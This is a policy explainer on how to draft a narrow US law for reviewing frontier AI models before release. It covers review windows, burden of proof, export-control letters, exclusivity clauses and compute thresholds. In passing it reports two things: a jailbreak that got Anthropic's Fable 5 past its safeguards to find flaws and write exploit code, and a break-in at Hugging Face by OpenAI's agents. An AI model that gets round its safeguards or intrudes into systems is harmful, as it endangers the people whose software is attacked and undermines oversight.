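# Drafting a narrow government review of AI models before release: triggers, deadlines and a presumption of approval

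## What pre-release review is and why it became a live question in 2026

In a pre-release review, a government or someone working for it examines an AI model before the developer releases it. Most versions also give the government some power to delay or stop the release. The debate is about frontier models, which Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, describes as the most advanced yet created, able to reason through complex problems, write software and run agents that use digital tools on their own. In 2026 the main worry was hacking, because a model that finds and exploits software flaws can help a thief as well as a hospital's security team. As of December 2026, no federal statute in the United States requires such a review. There is a voluntary program with an unpublished framework behind it, and a set of bills would replace both.

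### What counts as a release

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Developers let other people use it in three main ways.

In a limited preview, the developer keeps the weights and opens the model to a few chosen organizations. With hosted access, the developer still controls the machines that hold the weights, but any customer can send requests over the internet, as with ChatGPT and Claude. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and change it.

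For someone drafting a law, hosted access and published weights differ in how much can be done after a mistake. A developer can switch off hosted access within hours. In June 2026 an export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service for nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy points out that every customer who had built on those models lost a critical supplier without warning. Switching a model off also doesn't undo the harm already done with it, but it lets the government stop further use. The government can't do this with published weights, because copies are on private machines all over the world, beyond the reach of any order. A user with modest skill can also train the safeguards away.

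The argument for reviewing models before release, and not only afterwards, is strongest for open weights, but American policy has gone the other way. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported, citing three people familiar with the plan, that the White House framework would leave out open-weight models. The exemption is easier to defend for now because those models do not yet match the top American ones, but it gets harder to defend as the gap closes.

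The word "release" also usually doesn't cover internal use, when a developer's own staff and AI agents work with a new model before any outsider does.

### Three families of regime, five questions

Under voluntary testing, a developer agrees to let testers examine a model and can still release it whatever they find. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has tested models this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models since 2024, and many of the other leading labs joined in the first week of May 2026, according to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026).

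Under a notification regime, a developer must notify the government and wait a fixed time, and may then release the model unless the government objects. Licensing goes further by making release unlawful until the government approves it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described something close to licensing when he spoke of advanced systems being "proven safe" before release and compared the process to federal review of new drugs. Castro reports the remark in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, which argues against the idea.

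Whichever family they choose, drafters have to settle five things:

1. Which models does it cover? The trigger is the test that decides which models and which releases a developer must submit, and a covered model is one that meets it. A voluntary program can afford to be vague here, since a developer who dislikes the answer can walk away.
2. What can justify a block? A ground for blocking is a risk named in the law, such as serious help with cyberattacks, that can justify delaying, conditioning or stopping a release. If the law has no list, any official's worry will do.
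3. Who must prove it? The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Licensing normally puts that burden on the developer. A presumption of approval puts it on the government: the release goes ahead unless the government shows that a ground for blocking is met.
4. How long does it take? The review clock is the period within which the government must decide, along with the rules for starting, pausing and extending it.
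5. What does silence mean? When the deadline passes without a decision, either the model keeps waiting or the law treats it as approved. The second rule is called deemed approval.

A regime can move from one family to another without any announcement, often through its answer to the fifth question. Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the duty to public generative AI services in 2023, adding a security assessment. Loesel describes the registry as light at first. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and fit "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. If companies had been entitled to go ahead after, say, thirty days without a reply, officials would have had to object openly or allow the release.

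### From Mythos to the December bills

In January 2025, at the start of his second term, Donald Trump rescinded a Joe Biden order that required frontier labs to share safety test results with the government. For more than a year, his administration mostly left the labs alone.

Claude Mythos Preview changed attitudes toward pre-release review. Anthropic built the model in April 2026, decided against a general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. In a statement that Castro quotes, Anthropic warned that only the best human experts might still outdo such models at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real advance in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.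 By early May, before that review appeared, the White House was considering a scheme that would give the National Security Agency (NSA) and other offices first access to new models.

The resulting draft order only asked agencies to design a voluntary process in which the government could examine a model for up to 90 days before its wider release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to a summary by the lobbying firm BGR. The length of the window affects government staffing as well as the companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in about three months. If each model had used a full 90-day window, reviewers would have been examining about six at any one time, compared with about two under a 30-day window and about one under a 14-day window.

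Trump was due to sign on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, had phoned that morning, reportedly to pass on the fear that a voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies against China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's movement had pushed in the other direction, asking him to make testing mandatory.

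Twelve days later Trump signed after all, in private. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns the government's own defenses. It sets 30-day deadlines for protecting military and civilian networks, creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding and patching software flaws, and directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who break into computers with AI. Section 3 covers new models. It gives the agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the NSA's director will use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Also within 60 days, they must create a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

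Under the text, the 30-day window comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government pick together. Most accounts say only "before release", but general release may come much later. A drafter who borrows the 30-day figure should notice that it was written for the start of a limited preview.

The order answers few of the five questions. Whether a model is covered depends on a classified threshold. The order creates no power to block a release, so it sets no grounds for blocking and neither side has anything to prove. The limit is 30 days, but the order does not specify when the count begins or what happens if the government is still testing on day 31. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer limits only how officials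 may read Section 3, and Section 5 preserves every power the agencies already hold by law, including export control.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost overall, since "practically the same document" was signed. The main change was the cut from 90 days to 30, and the other notable change added the Secretary of Commerce to the chain of consultation.

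The framework was ready by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Meanwhile, the government was already influencing releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week gated rollout, in which roughly 100 organizations had approved access, according to De Mooy, with no published criteria for approval. De Mooy writes that companies probably went along because they expected resisting to be worse for them than complying.

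Over the summer, a run of hacking incidents involving AI agents, above all the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, raised the pressure again. On September 29, Trump responded by reaching a voluntary accord with industry leaders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed what Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls on what their models can do, an independent external auditor to check those controls, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes a line in which the signatories concede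 that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. None of the reported steps gives the government a say over a particular release.

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The group has 120 days, which points to recommendations in early 2027. Its members and patrons disagree about oversight. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of it, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Curi's sources also said that voluntary reviews within the Commerce Department had by then covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.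 On December 3 the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on the accord's first dates. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Congress has moved toward binding rules. By December 4 there were three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts one Republican backer across the three. Democrats take over both houses in January, but they will still need Republican votes to pass anything.

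### Who wants what

Opponents of any pre-approval include the Center for Data Innovation, where Castro's piece appeared, and the James Madison Institute, where Loesel works. Castro rejects the comparison with drugs, arguing that a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing, and that American law punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of clearing it in advance. Castro also expects political interference and delay, citing safety reviews of new aircraft that take five to nine years. Loesel gives an example of how politics might enter: this year the government might require a guardrail against cyberweapons, and a later administration might require an explanation of why the model disagrees with federal policy. Both would keep voluntary testing at CAISI, and Castro would give it more money. The aircraft figure is a much stronger argument against open-ended licensing than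 against a review that ends in release after 30 days. Castro's objection that foreign developers will keep publishing open weights is harder to address, because no deadline or burden of proof in an American statute would stop them.

A second camp accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a release and wants rules to limit that power. De Mooy considers security review of dual-use technology reasonable, but asks for published thresholds, a maximum review period, release by default when the period ends, a closed list of possible decisions with written reasons, and an appeal. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who defended the voluntary May draft, reach a similar position for political reasons. They argue that without a settled process, the government gets access through back channels, and the first serious AI-enabled attack will produce panicked rules, so Congress has to provide stability.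 People in this camp can differ a lot over how strong the power should be. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) complains that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. If a narrow law sets grounds that are too tight or requires too much proof, the government ends up with less leverage than it had informally.

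The MONITOR Act is the clearest proposal for full licensing. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues remark would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Much of the case for licensing rests on distrust of the companies. In a letter to the Senate dated September 16, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote that developers had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents and could not be left to set their own safety rules. The coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation, which would be less strict than licensing each model. Supporters of licensing go further because they think an inconclusive test should block a model's release if the potential harm is catastrophic and irreversible. This would delay safe models too. Scott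 Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, objects to the whole approach because he expects rules based on today's knowledge to work badly as the technology changes. A few legislators want to go beyond licensing to prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, call a radical position that is nevertheless gaining traction.

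## Choosing the legal basis: export controls, an executive order or a new statute

Most of that argument is about a law that Congress hasn't passed. Until it does, the government needs another source of power over releases, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on export law. This matters for drafting a statute because a new law that leaves the government's export powers untouched may change very little.

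### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent weeks before the release trying to break the safeguards, for a total of thousands of hours.

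Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes' notice. It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

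The letter contained no details of the security concern, and at first Anthropic had only verbal evidence. It published a fuller rebuttal in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company tested them. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but the government had the same report and could have run the same comparison.

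*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) pointed out that whether the comparison matters depends on which standard the government chooses, and nobody had announced that choice. Anthropic's results nearly settle the case if the government restricts only what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, but they are irrelevant if a dangerous capability is enough by itself to justify restrictions. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if it became the general standard, since no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks.

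The government's reasons came out slowly and were never fully consistent. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls. At a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that assessing models was CAISI's job. Hoefer mentions another explanation, from a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this with the company.

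On June 26 a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. He cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counts 18 days from shutdown to withdrawal. De Mooy's count of 19 runs to July 1, when customers regained access.

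In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding work. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. It publicly promised officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Some of this was work it was already doing. But a company whose main product is off the market has little leverage to negotiate its future commitments.

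On June 18, four members of Congress, including Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Sam Liccardo, asked Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which laws the Department relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether it had tested them all against one standard. They also asked when officials first raised the concern with Anthropic and whether the company had a chance to fix it, as well as what would get the models switched back on, by when, and who would decide. If a statute had defined the grounds for an order, set deadlines and required reasons, the order itself would have contained most of these answers.

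### What an is-informed letter is

Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a named item now needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The Department doesn't publish the letters, and they often come before a broader public rule. They work well for stopping such sales because officials may have only two days to block a shipment bound for a weapons program, and collecting comments on a regulation could take three months.

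The letter to Anthropic was based on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation at 15 CFR 744.22(b), covers items at risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

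Mayer Brown describes several places where the Department went beyond earlier practice:

- It treated the model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, had covered only the weights. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.
- It treated hosted access as an export, although no weights change hands. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that remote access to software without a transfer of technology is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS that power, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it.
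- It took a provision tied to specific countries and applied it to every foreign person in the world.

Section 4817(b)(2) sets out interagency and public notice steps for interim controls. The House members asked whether the Department had followed them and, if not, why it could skip them. Kessler answered at the July hearing that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That answer describes the usual practice with letters, but it doesn't explain why that practice is enough when the letter also relies on section 4817.

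Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive thrown out, arguing among other things that it exceeded the Department's authority. Such lawsuits are hard to resolve within eighteen days, which is how long the order lasted. The Department withdrew the directive without disowning the legal theory behind it, so it can use that theory again.

### GPT-5.6: a request and a list of names

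While Anthropic's models were still off, the government approached OpenAI with a request instead of an order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. In OpenAI's own tests, the model found the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but no working one, which put it below the company's "critical" level for hacking.

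The limited preview opened on June 26. OpenAI said that it shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the government's role more strongly, telling staff that it would be "approving access customer by customer" (The Information, cited in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want this to become the "long-term default". David Sacks also objected, warning that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, 2026, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

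CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch, which OpenAI set for July 9. A White House official disputed that phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and adding that timing was up to the companies. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had still held back a finished product until officials were satisfied.

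### How a model gets cleared in late 2026

The government's involvement grew over the summer. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's June order had called for. Two sources told CNBC that the government would now approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official again denied that it "provides approvals". On August 4 officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026).

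The process ran more smoothly for GPT-6 Astra in September. Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed the model and that the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had requested no changes. According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), the model went first to business users in Daybreak, and a version with added safeguards was to follow for paying ChatGPT subscribers.

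These accounts are fairly consistent. A developer with a model near the frontier shows it to the government before launch. CAISI does much of the testing, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, calls it industry's primary point of contact for this work. The government can keep the model for up to 30 days. Officials raise any concerns and influence who gets early access, and the developer launches once officials have no more objections. In December, Hashim and colleagues still treated approval before release as the administration's current approach.

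The process isn't licensing by the strict definition, because releasing a model without the government's approval is still legal. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it still works like a license, because the Anthropic order is an implicit threat to every later release. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, also calls it an "informal" licensing regime. The best evidence for this view is Kessler's answer to Representative Ami Bera, which makes it hard to call the process voluntary in any ordinary sense. Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, and Kessler replied that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they skip the voluntary path.

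Astra's clean review suggests that officials weren't inventing demands for the sake of it, but outsiders can't check this, and some developers don't know the rules. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed the framework with selected large companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source ones. A small lab that wants to comply may not know whether the framework covers its model. More than 25 groups from left and right have asked for the framework to be published. The Center for American Progress raises the worse possibility that a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee shortly before an election. There's no sign that anyone has done this, but no published rule forbids it.

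### The three bases compared

A drafter can build on export law, on an executive order or on a new statute.

| | Export controls by letter | Executive order | New statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The company named in the letter | Federal agencies; developers only if they agree | Every developer that meets the trigger |
| Procedure the developer is owed | Very little: a private letter, without formal interagency sign-off | Whatever the order provides, which may rest on classified criteria | Whatever Congress writes: grounds, clock, reasons, appeal |
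| Reach over release to Americans | None directly, though the June order had that effect | None without consent or a separate legal power | Direct, within constitutional limits |
| How a successor changes it | A new letter | A new order | An act of Congress |

Export controls are fast and come with penalties, which explains their appeal in June. But they fit the problem poorly, because they apply to foreign persons and the concern was criminals and spies using Fable 5 to hack. How many Americans lose access under such an order depends on whether the developer can verify its users' nationality. A developer able to do so could have kept serving every American customer, including any American criminals. Anthropic couldn't, so an order about foreigners also cut off American hospitals and banks.

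BIS could use export law more carefully. Mayer Brown suggests that once the agency knows which technical features worry it, it could publish a control in a holding category for newly identified items. Developers would then at least know the threshold, but the control would still govern only exports, and the Commerce Secretary could still send private letters.

An executive order is quick to write and can organize the agencies, but it can't give them powers that Congress hasn't granted. Executive Order 14409 stays within this limit by disclaiming any licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray expected that voluntary arrangements of this sort could become expectations that companies feel unable to ignore, and by September that had largely happened. The next president can also revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, so a presumption of approval in an executive order would be a promise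 by the current president about how current officials will behave.

Only a statute can bind both developers and officials. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for one because ad hoc governance leaves the final decision to the White House, and would make vetting mandatory. People who want a much lighter regime have the same reason to prefer a statute, since only a statute can make a deadline or a burden of proof binding. But Congress is slow, and a hostile administration can withhold money from a review office that it can't abolish. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically even now.

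Opponents of any pre-approval, including Castro and Loesel, would say that a statute makes permanent a review that might otherwise fade. That argument was stronger before June. They prefer voluntary testing with no power to block a release, but developers don't have that today, and doing nothing leaves the is-informed letter in place.

### Closing the side door

Suppose Congress passes a narrow statute that gives the government 30 days to review a model and lets the developer release it unless officials prove that a listed risk is present. On day 30, officials have a worrying jailbreak report but not enough evidence to stop the release under the Act. They can still block it that evening by sending the developer an is-informed letter, without proving anything. In practice, they wouldn't have to send the letter, because a developer that knows it could arrive will wait for informal approval,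 as OpenAI did. Informal talks would then begin when the 30 days end.

An exclusivity clause is meant to prevent this. In its basic form, it bars federal officials from blocking a release on the grounds listed in the Act except by using the Act. Whether it works depends on the details, and the June letter is a good test case. A jailbreak that exposed hacking skills alarmed officials, but the legal ground they cited was diversion to foreign military intelligence. If the Act lists "serious help with cyberattacks" and the clause protects developers only from blocks on that ground, Commerce Department lawyers will point out that diversion is a different ground.

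A tighter version looks at the effect of the government's action and ignores the label:

> No federal officer or agency may delay, condition, restrict or stop the release of a covered model, or general access to it, because of what the model can do, except by an order under this Act.

This would have covered the June letter. But unlike the basic form, it would prevent anyone in government from blocking a release over a risk Congress left off its list, such as one other than hacking or biological weapons, until Congress amended the list. Those who doubt that legislators can foresee the risks of next year's models will prefer the basic form and accept that some restrictions may still be imposed outside the review. A compromise is to keep the basic form and add a sentence that bars the use of two named powers, interim controls under section 4817 and is-informed letters, for hosted access to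 covered models. Naming the powers matters because courts are reluctant to find that a new statute has implicitly repealed part of an old one.

Either version needs exceptions. Export law should still stop a developer from sending model weights to a foreign army, and sanctions and criminal investigations should continue as before. A workable rule would exempt measures aimed at a particular recipient but not those that restrict a model's general availability. The June letter applied to every foreign person, so it clearly restricted general availability.

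The Center for American Progress instead wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used". Officials would keep all their powers but could no longer use them quietly. This is easier to pass because it takes no power from the president, and it leaves officials better able to respond to risks that Congress overlooked. But it doesn't shift the burden of proof. A court reviewing an export order would presumably apply export law, which doesn't make the government show what the new Act would require. Disclosure is therefore a useful addition to exclusivity, but a weak substitute if the drafter wants a presumption of approval.

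Informal pressure is harder to legislate against. The GPT-5.6 preview involved no order, so a ban on orders would not have directly prevented it. Exclusivity would have helped indirectly by removing the most obvious threat behind the request, the use of export law. But a developer with government contracts would still have other reasons to comply, such as the risk of losing them. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that this led some observers to suspect that the June order singled the company out.

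Congress can't ban informal contact between developers and the government, and it shouldn't, because a developer and a tester who talk early will fix many problems without any order. But the Act could require that any request to delay a release, limit it or change its list of customers be in writing, come from a named official and state that the developer is free to refuse. Copies would go to the oversight committees, and the review clock would keep running while the developer considered the request. The Act could also forbid retaliation in contracting, though a company would struggle to prove it. These rules wouldn't stop a determined White House, but they would have let Congress see June's customer-by-customer approvals as they happened.

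### Emergencies

The obvious objection to exclusivity is that some threats develop too quickly for the procedure. The events of June support this. The government had helped test Fable 5 before launch, yet the jailbreak surfaced within three days of release. A law that covers only the period before release would not have helped. Hoefer, who otherwise criticizes how the order came about, grants that a government may reasonably act before it is certain when a capability can't be taken back once it has spread. In a real emergency a president will use whatever power is available, so it's better for the law to provide a limited power.

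Hashim and colleagues report that under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency halting orders almost immediately. The Center for American Progress distrusts this administration, but it also thinks Congress may have to provide a temporary power to restrict a model. The danger is that officials would call every disagreement an emergency, as they certainly would have in June.

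So the reserve power has to be burdensome to use. The Secretary should sign the order personally, and the developer should receive the grounds and evidence with it, in classified form if necessary. The order should go no further than the problem requires. Anthropic's eventual fix sent blocked requests to a weaker model and left the rest of Fable 5 unchanged, and an order could have required that from the start. The order should expire after a short fixed time unless the government proves its case under the ordinary standard, and officials shouldn't be able to renew it on the same evidence.

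A seven-day limit would have ended the June suspension on June 19, and a fourteen-day limit would have ended it on June 26, only four days before Lutnick did. With the longer limit, most of the gain would have come from the other conditions. Anthropic would have known the charge and when the order would lapse, and it would not have had to make promises about future models to get this one back.

The exclusivity clause's start date also needs care. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the clause took effect at signing and the review office opened 18 months later, the government would have only its emergency power in between and would be tempted to use it for everything. If the clause waited for the office to open, the present informal system would continue until then, and an administration that preferred that system could delay hiring. A drafter can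 tie exclusivity to the day the office accepts its first submission or to a fixed date, whichever comes first.

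## Drafting the trigger: which models and which releases must be submitted

An exclusivity clause that protects only covered models leaves out small developers whose models fall below the trigger. They escape review, but the Commerce Department can still send them is-informed letters. So a drafter who wants a narrow trigger should have the clause protect every model.

Lawmakers have put more effort into defining which models the trigger covers than which releases, and they usually sort models by how much computing went into them.

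### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, the January 2025 export rule on model weights and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise.

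The main advantage of the measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. For language models, the usual rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights in use at each step and the tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10^25. Its developer would know months ahead that it was just under the American line, and could trim the next one to stay there.

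The strongest evidence against relying on compute alone came on December 4. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A law whose only trigger was 10^26 operations would not have required Anthropic to submit most of that year's Claude models.

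It might still have covered the models that alarmed officials in June. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. Nesov also guesses that new training methods in 2026 are about three times as compute-efficient. By that guess, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could now match it with 10^26. These are an outsider's estimates, but any gain in efficiency will let stronger models fall below a fixed compute threshold.

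Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the training-compute threshold from 10^26 FLOPs to 10^25. It had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

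David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, and that the cost would fall on smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The gap is narrower than he assumed, since Anthropic disclosed four days later that most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of 10^27. His concern about smaller developers is stronger. In October he wrote that the bill Anthropic was circulating would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As chips get cheaper, more companies will exceed any fixed threshold, and many of them will be far behind the leading developers.

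A compute threshold also applies equally to every kind of model, so a huge model that only makes video would need review while a small one built for hacking would not. In July, Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reported. Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models, and one specialized for security work may matter more to a reviewer than a general model many times its size. Biden's order addressed this problem in biology by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A drafter can do the same for other named specialties. The law should also say how to count compute for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers. If only the small model's own training counts, developers could easily use distillation to stay under the threshold.

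### Revenue and research spending

Revenue and spending thresholds measure the developer instead of the model. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, an early Anthropic proposal would have covered companies with about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company wanted to cover only developers that had a model above 10^25 operations and either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

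A revenue threshold alone would miss a lab that has raised billions and sold nothing, so it makes sense to cover companies that spend heavily on AI research as well. A company's accountants can tell it well in advance whether it is covered, provided that the law defines the terms. The law needs to say whether research spending includes salaries and free computing from an investor, and whether affiliates count together. Without a rule on affiliates, a large lab could avoid review by putting its riskiest project into a subsidiary.

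Spending is also arguably a better indicator of which developers are at the frontier than the size of one training run. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in computing for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the companies advancing the frontier are the ones buying the most research computing, and a developer can't easily cut that to avoid a law without falling behind.

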